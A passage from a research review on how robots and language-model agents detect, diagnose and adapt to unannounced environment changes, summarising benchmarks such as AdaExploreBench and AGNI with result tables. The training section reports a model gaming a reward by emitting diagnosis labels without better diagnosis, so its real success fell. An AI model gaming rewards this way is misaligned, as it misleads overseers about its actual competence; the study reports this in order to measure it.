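Their agent sorts what it observes into a fixed number of states and estimates a separate causal graph for each. To decide where to experiment, it gives itself a reward for uncertainty about the current graph:

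$$R=\sum_{i,j}H(\hat M_{ij}),$$

where $\hat M_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$, and $H$ is the entropy. An arrow with a probability of 50% adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 95% adds only about 0.3. The agent therefore seeks out situations in which it doesn't know what affects what. It then changes a variable and checks which others respond.

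Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated chemistry task in which the graph depends on the state of the objects. In unfamiliar states with two corrupted variables, it predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for the best earlier method, but the margins of error were 14 and 10 points. Accuracy fell to 48% without the step that checks arrows by intervening. In a second version of the task, removing that step lowered accuracy only from 52% to 50%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether seeking out changes in the graph improves predictions.

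The agent also learns by updating its weights, so it doesn't adapt in context. And because it infers the state of the world from its current observation alone, it must assign the same graph to two doors that look identical, even if it has just pushed one and found it locked. An agent with memory could avoid this mistake.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) adds that causal structure helps only if it applies to the right variables. One of its models treated interventions as changes to internal coordinates that need not match any real variable. This was enough to predict the next step after familiar actions, but not to simulate several steps after a new intervention. With ten variables, a model with a learned graph over the observed variables did almost as well as one with the true graph (errors of 0.25 and 0.24). With twenty, the learned graph missed a few arrows and the gap widened (0.41 and 0.34).

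### Costly experiments and familiar changes

Experiments can be expensive, dangerous or impossible. Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot gathering even a few minutes of data on rocky ground may fall and break before it has adapted. A hospital can't give patients sepsis to see how it affects their temperature, and Zhao and colleagues note that some states can't be reached by any sequence of interventions. When experiments are possible, they are usually worth doing. In *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025), an agent recovered hidden causal graphs through repeated interventions and beat methods that only observe, except on the most limited budgets.

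Most of the changes these robots handled also resembled changes from training. Rapid Motor Adaptation trained its robot with loads of up to 6 kg, and its simulated tests used up to 7 kg. The real robot, however, carried 12 kg, its own weight, and walked down stairs in 70% of attempts despite never having trained on them. Eschmann and colleagues trained their network on drones whose maximum thrust was at most 5 times their weight. On a simulated drone with a ratio of 12, the network stayed in control but made large errors in height. It flew very well once the researchers capped the ratio at 5.

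ForkWorld reversed the effects of "up" and "down", but none of the reported robot tests reversed the effect of a motor command. A controller can often recover from a weak motor or a heavy load by pushing harder in the usual direction, which would make the error worse if the motor were reversed.

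## Language-model agents when the rules change without notice

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a calendar or a command line. Its context includes a record of its calls and their results. When the software around it changes, the agent has a problem similar to that of a robot with a motor that has started to run backwards. The robot would have to notice that it was moving the wrong way, work out that the motor was reversed, and change its commands. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier research in dividing adaptation into detecting a change, diagnosing it and updating behaviour.

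These steps require different amounts of causal knowledge. To notice a change, an agent only has to compare a result with what it expected. To diagnose the change, it has to work back from the result to the mechanism that changed, so it must know which changes could have caused that result. It can revise its plan to fit the diagnosis, or skip the diagnosis and try alternatives until one works.

### Noticing that something is wrong

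In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents noticed a problem separately from what they did next. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service, with at most 15 tool calls per trial. Partway through, one call timed out, asked for a tool that had disappeared, failed because a parameter had a new name, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Another language model, which didn't know whether anything had gone wrong, judged from the agent's reply whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

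The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Even when the call had worked normally, they reported a problem 26.8% of the time. An error message makes the change almost explicit, but to catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as the capacity of a fuel tank when a fuel reading exceeds it. Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and this made no difference.

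Noticing a fault was only weakly related to recovering from it. Kraishan found that three reasoning models noticed faults less often than standard models from the same families (by 9.3 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), but recovered about equally often. This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't matter, because most of the faults went away after one call and retrying was often enough. Kraishan also checked only the final state of the environment, so an agent that passed a wrong number on to the user could count as having recovered.

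Some tests reveal that something has changed, but not what. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game in which the rules change every 25 steps and the agent's log can contain the line "ENV SHIFT". None of the five models won more than half of its games at any grid size. But the game also has hidden tiles, unreliable observations and moves that fail at random, so the losses can't be attributed to the rule changes alone.

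### Identifying a new rule

A lasting change is harder to deal with when the agent can detect it only from its own results. *GLOVE* (2026) gives the example of an online shop where "warm color" means yellow at first and red later, although the instructions and the interface stay the same.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 tasks with changes of this kind. In one, the agent schedules factory production. For each order, it is given eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour, and chooses among four actions, such as leaving the schedule alone or moving the order to other machines. A hidden rule determines the best action from three of the eight numbers. The agent is told four general forms the rule might take, but not which one applies, which numbers matter or in which direction.

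The agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 probe cases and see how every action would score on them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. In the factory, for instance, rising output used to call for a weaker action and now calls for a stronger one.

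By default, the agent's context keeps its probes and scores but not the cases it has already decided. The agent can therefore tell from a falling score that something has changed, but not what. It has 40 to 56 cases left to adapt and faces only this one kind of change.

Wang and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for near-best actions. Random choices score 0% on average and perfect ones score 100%. Just before the change and again at the end, they also asked each model which factors mattered and in which direction. They used the answers to calculate how well the model had identified the change, on a scale that penalises missed changes and reported changes that hadn't happened. They also ran two further conditions, one in which the rule never changed and one in which the old cases stayed in the context as evidence.

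| Model | Accuracy | Change identified | Accuracy if the rule never changes | Accuracy with evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 67.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 50.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 41.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 36.5% |
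| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% |

For the six models in the main analysis, keeping the rule fixed added 6.2 points on average and supplying evidence added 9.4. Including Qwen3.5 9B, which that analysis leaves out, changes the averages to 5.3 and 10.3. Evidence didn't help every model. Qwen3.8 27B probed much less when it could read old cases and almost never repeated an earlier probe to see whether the answer had changed, so evidence from before the change may have misled it.

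### Does adapting require identifying the change?

The four most accurate models rank in the same order on identifying the change. However, a comparison of eight models can't show that a model has to identify a change in order to adapt to it, because stronger models tend to be better at both. For example, the number of probes correlates with accuracy across the eight models almost as closely as identifying the change does (0.92 compared with 0.93), but when Wang and colleagues forced the models to probe more, average accuracy didn't improve. GPT-6 Luna made three times as many probes and scored 2.8 points lower.

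Comparing each model with itself is more informative. Supplying evidence raised the accuracy of GPT-6 Luna by 16 points and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 17, but neither got better at identifying the change. Forced probing improved Qwen3.8 27B's identification of the change from 26% to 39% but raised its accuracy by only one point. A model can therefore improve at either task with little or no improvement at the other. However, some of the benefit of extra evidence probably came before the rule changed, so these figures don't isolate adaptation. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a model was more accurate in the episodes where it identified the change, which would be a more direct test.

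Even the best models rarely identified the whole change. Gemini 3.8 Flash found both the replacement and the reversal in 19.5% of episodes, and GPT-6 Sol in 17.6%. The six models that did clearly better than chance lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

Reversals were harder for the models to identify than replacements. Across all eight models, the answers contained 34% of the replacements but 11% of the reversals. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they got credit for a reversal only if they had the direction right both before and after the change. But in the factory task, GPT-6 Sol had the old direction right and still missed the reversal. After the change, it tried two probes that differed only in the trend in output. With the higher trend, the score of a stronger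 action rose from −0.08 to 0.12 and that of a weaker action fell from 0.67 to 0.51, the opposite of what the old rule implied. The model then chose the strongest action for an order on a line whose output was falling steeply, which was consistent with the old rule. It scored −0.33, when the best action would have scored 0.50. At the end, it named the new factor correctly but still gave the old direction for the trend.

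Knowing the old rule should make the new one much easier to find. There are 448 ways to choose three of the eight numbers and a direction for each. A model that knew the old rule and what kind of change to expect would need to consider at most 60 of them. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts this advantage, but the models in AdaExploreBench had to work out for themselves what kind of change had occurred.

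The task also requires less causal knowledge than a full graph contains. An agent can set all eight numbers in a probe, so it never has to know whether any of them affects another. It only needs to learn how they determine the best action, and with enough probes it could learn this from scratch, like the learner that only counts.

### The cost of not being told

Singh and colleagues measured directly how much agents lose because nobody tells them what has changed. Their tasks take place in a terminal, where an agent types commands to process files, repair software or start a server. They built a pipeline called AGNI that uses GPT-5.5 to create altered versions of existing tasks:

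1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times, and an analysis of the attempts lists what the solutions took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder.
2. The pipeline changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false, but leaves the instructions and the test for success as they were.
3. It keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.

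In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. The original solutions used the standard command nohup. In the altered environment, nohup no longer starts the server, but the agent can still start it without that command.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks. The models had up to 32 turns per attempt, and each altered task had a single change. The table gives success rates for the largest set, which has 140 pairs of tasks.

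| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Average success fell from 84% to 53% on this set, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. GPT-5.4 mini beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by five points on the original tasks but trailed it by twelve on the altered ones. The figures probably understate how difficult software changes are in general, because the pipeline discarded any change on which GPT-5.5 failed all eight attempts.

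The researchers then added a statement to the instructions that described the change exactly but gave no advice on how to handle it. They calculated the share of the loss that this recovered:

$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{told}}-P_{\text{not told}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{not told}}},$$

where each $P$ is a success rate. The share averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the seven models. If a model lost 31 points when nobody told it about the change, which is the average loss, recovering 71.7% would give it back about 22 of them. The other 9 points are the cost of working in the altered environment even with the change known.

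All seven models performed worse when a shift was unannounced than when the same shift was announced, as Richens and Everitt expected. However, the experiment doesn't recreate the conditions of their theorem, because agents that were told about the change could still run commands and learn from the results.

To find out where the other agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of their attempts. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 noticed something unexpected about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, and differed mostly in what they did next. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of attempts and found a way around it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok 4.20.

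GPT-5.5 could also fail at this point. In one task, the agent has to count the lines containing words such as "ERROR" in some log files. The altered files store text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing and gives no error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there. In one attempt by GPT-5.4 mini, the model looked at a file's raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

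More reasoning between commands helped some models. GPT-5.4 mini's success on the altered tasks rose from 42% at low reasoning effort to 62% at high effort, while Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort. These results partly conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models recovered no better than standard ones, but Kraishan limited their reasoning to 2,048 tokens at a time and used faults that mostly went away on their own.

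GPT-5.5 and the other models in these tests are no longer the newest. AdaExploreBench tested two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and both still had trouble with unannounced changes. Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so the scores don't show the limits of what agents can do.

### Diagnosis or trial and error

An agent might succeed in an altered environment by trying other commands until one works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes a test in which this is the best an agent can do. The agent schedules meetings using three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at any time, calls to the others return only a failure message, and the working group can change up to three times in 90 turns. The agent never learns why a group stopped working and wouldn't benefit from knowing.

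GPT-5.5 usually coped by calling several groups at once. When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed the task in 87% of turns, although only about a quarter of its calls went to that group. Ye also calculated a stricter score, the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each possible change. Ye then told the models to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models, MiMo V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, hardly improved.

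The same strategy works in the Wisconsin card-sorting task, a psychological test in which people match cards by colour, shape or number and the correct attribute changes without notice. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the best strategy is to keep an attribute while it works and switch when it fails. But *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that the language models of the time were much less accurate than people on the task, even though the instructions said that the correct attribute would change.

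Trial and error works here because there are only three options, a failure is obvious, and a wrong guess does little harm. An agent that follows the rule will fail at most twice after each change. In a terminal, the number of possible commands is practically unlimited, and an agent may not find out that its work is wrong until it has finished.

AGNI's results suggest that diagnosis is more useful under these conditions. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it diagnosed the change and then found a way around it, but 68% of the time when it found a way around it without a diagnosis. The difference was larger for weaker models, such as GPT-OSS 120B (64% and 22%) and Mistral Large 3 (57% and 16%). *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports a related result for tools whose names and descriptions change after deployment. Adding software that repairs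 the agent's calls raised one model's score from 0.635 to 0.845, and a second attempt alone couldn't explain the improvement.

These comparisons don't prove that the diagnosis caused the success, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to handle. The labels could also be biased, since the model that assigned them was given both the change and the outcome of the attempt, and it could count only diagnoses that the agent wrote down.

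An agent may also need only a rough diagnosis. In another AGNI task, a script won't start because its first line contains an extra invisible character. GPT-5.4 mini's tentative diagnosis was that the first line named the wrong program or had Windows line endings. It ran the script through a different command, which avoided the problem, and passed all the tests without confirming the cause. As with the walking robot's weak motor or heavy load, the likely causes had the same remedy.

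### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can teach this kind of adaptation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 terminal tasks. In one version of the training, all the tasks were ordinary. In another, half were ordinary and the rest were altered versions of the same tasks. They fixed the weights again during testing and used only tasks that had not appeared in training.

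| Training of Qwen3 8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with each action's purpose stated | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model much better at the original tasks but barely helped it adapt. Training on altered environments more than doubled its success on new altered tasks, consistent with earlier results on the variety of training environments. A larger model, Qwen3 14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5%. The smaller model improved only from 2.7% to 5.0% on a harder set of tasks.

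For the last row of the table, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The labelling helped, but rewarding signs of diagnosis did not. In one experiment, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after it labelled an action as diagnosing or revising. With this reward, it used one of these labels soon after 88% of its failures, up from 32%, but its success on the altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right, so the model could earn it without understanding the problem any better.

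### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Diagnosing a software fault can require detailed causal knowledge. In one AGNI task, the agent writes an application that stores its database address in a settings file, but a variable in the altered environment overrides that file and refers to a script that doesn't exist. In a successful attempt, GPT-5.5 started the application, read the error message, traced it to the variable and set the address inside the application. It had to know that the variable affects the database connection and overrides the settings file.

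GPT-5.5 probably knew about faults like these before it started. Singh and colleagues had a model rate how plausible the changes were, and 72% scored at least 4 out of 5, meaning that they resembled changes that happen in deployed software. Manuals and forum posts describe many such faults and their remedies, so an agent trained on them only needs the context to identify which fault is present. We therefore can't tell from AGNI's results whether an agent reasoned from a causal model of the software or recognised an error message it had read about. The results also don't show that agents can learn an unfamiliar causal graph from context.

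*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes part of this advantage by giving tools meaningless names, so an agent has to find out what each one does. In one condition, the link between names and functions also drifts over time. The agents tended to search exhaustively even when the next step was already in the map they had built, so they failed to use some of the knowledge they needed.

Another option is to give agents the causal structure. Song (2026) did this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, for agents with several components whose actions affect one another. Models that had only learned to predict recorded behaviour could predict the recordings accurately but still mispredict the effects of the agent's own actions. Adding causal structure improved planning, most clearly in tool-use systems where one action directly determines whether another will work. Song concludes that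 a causal model helps when the agent can identify the dependencies and act on them.
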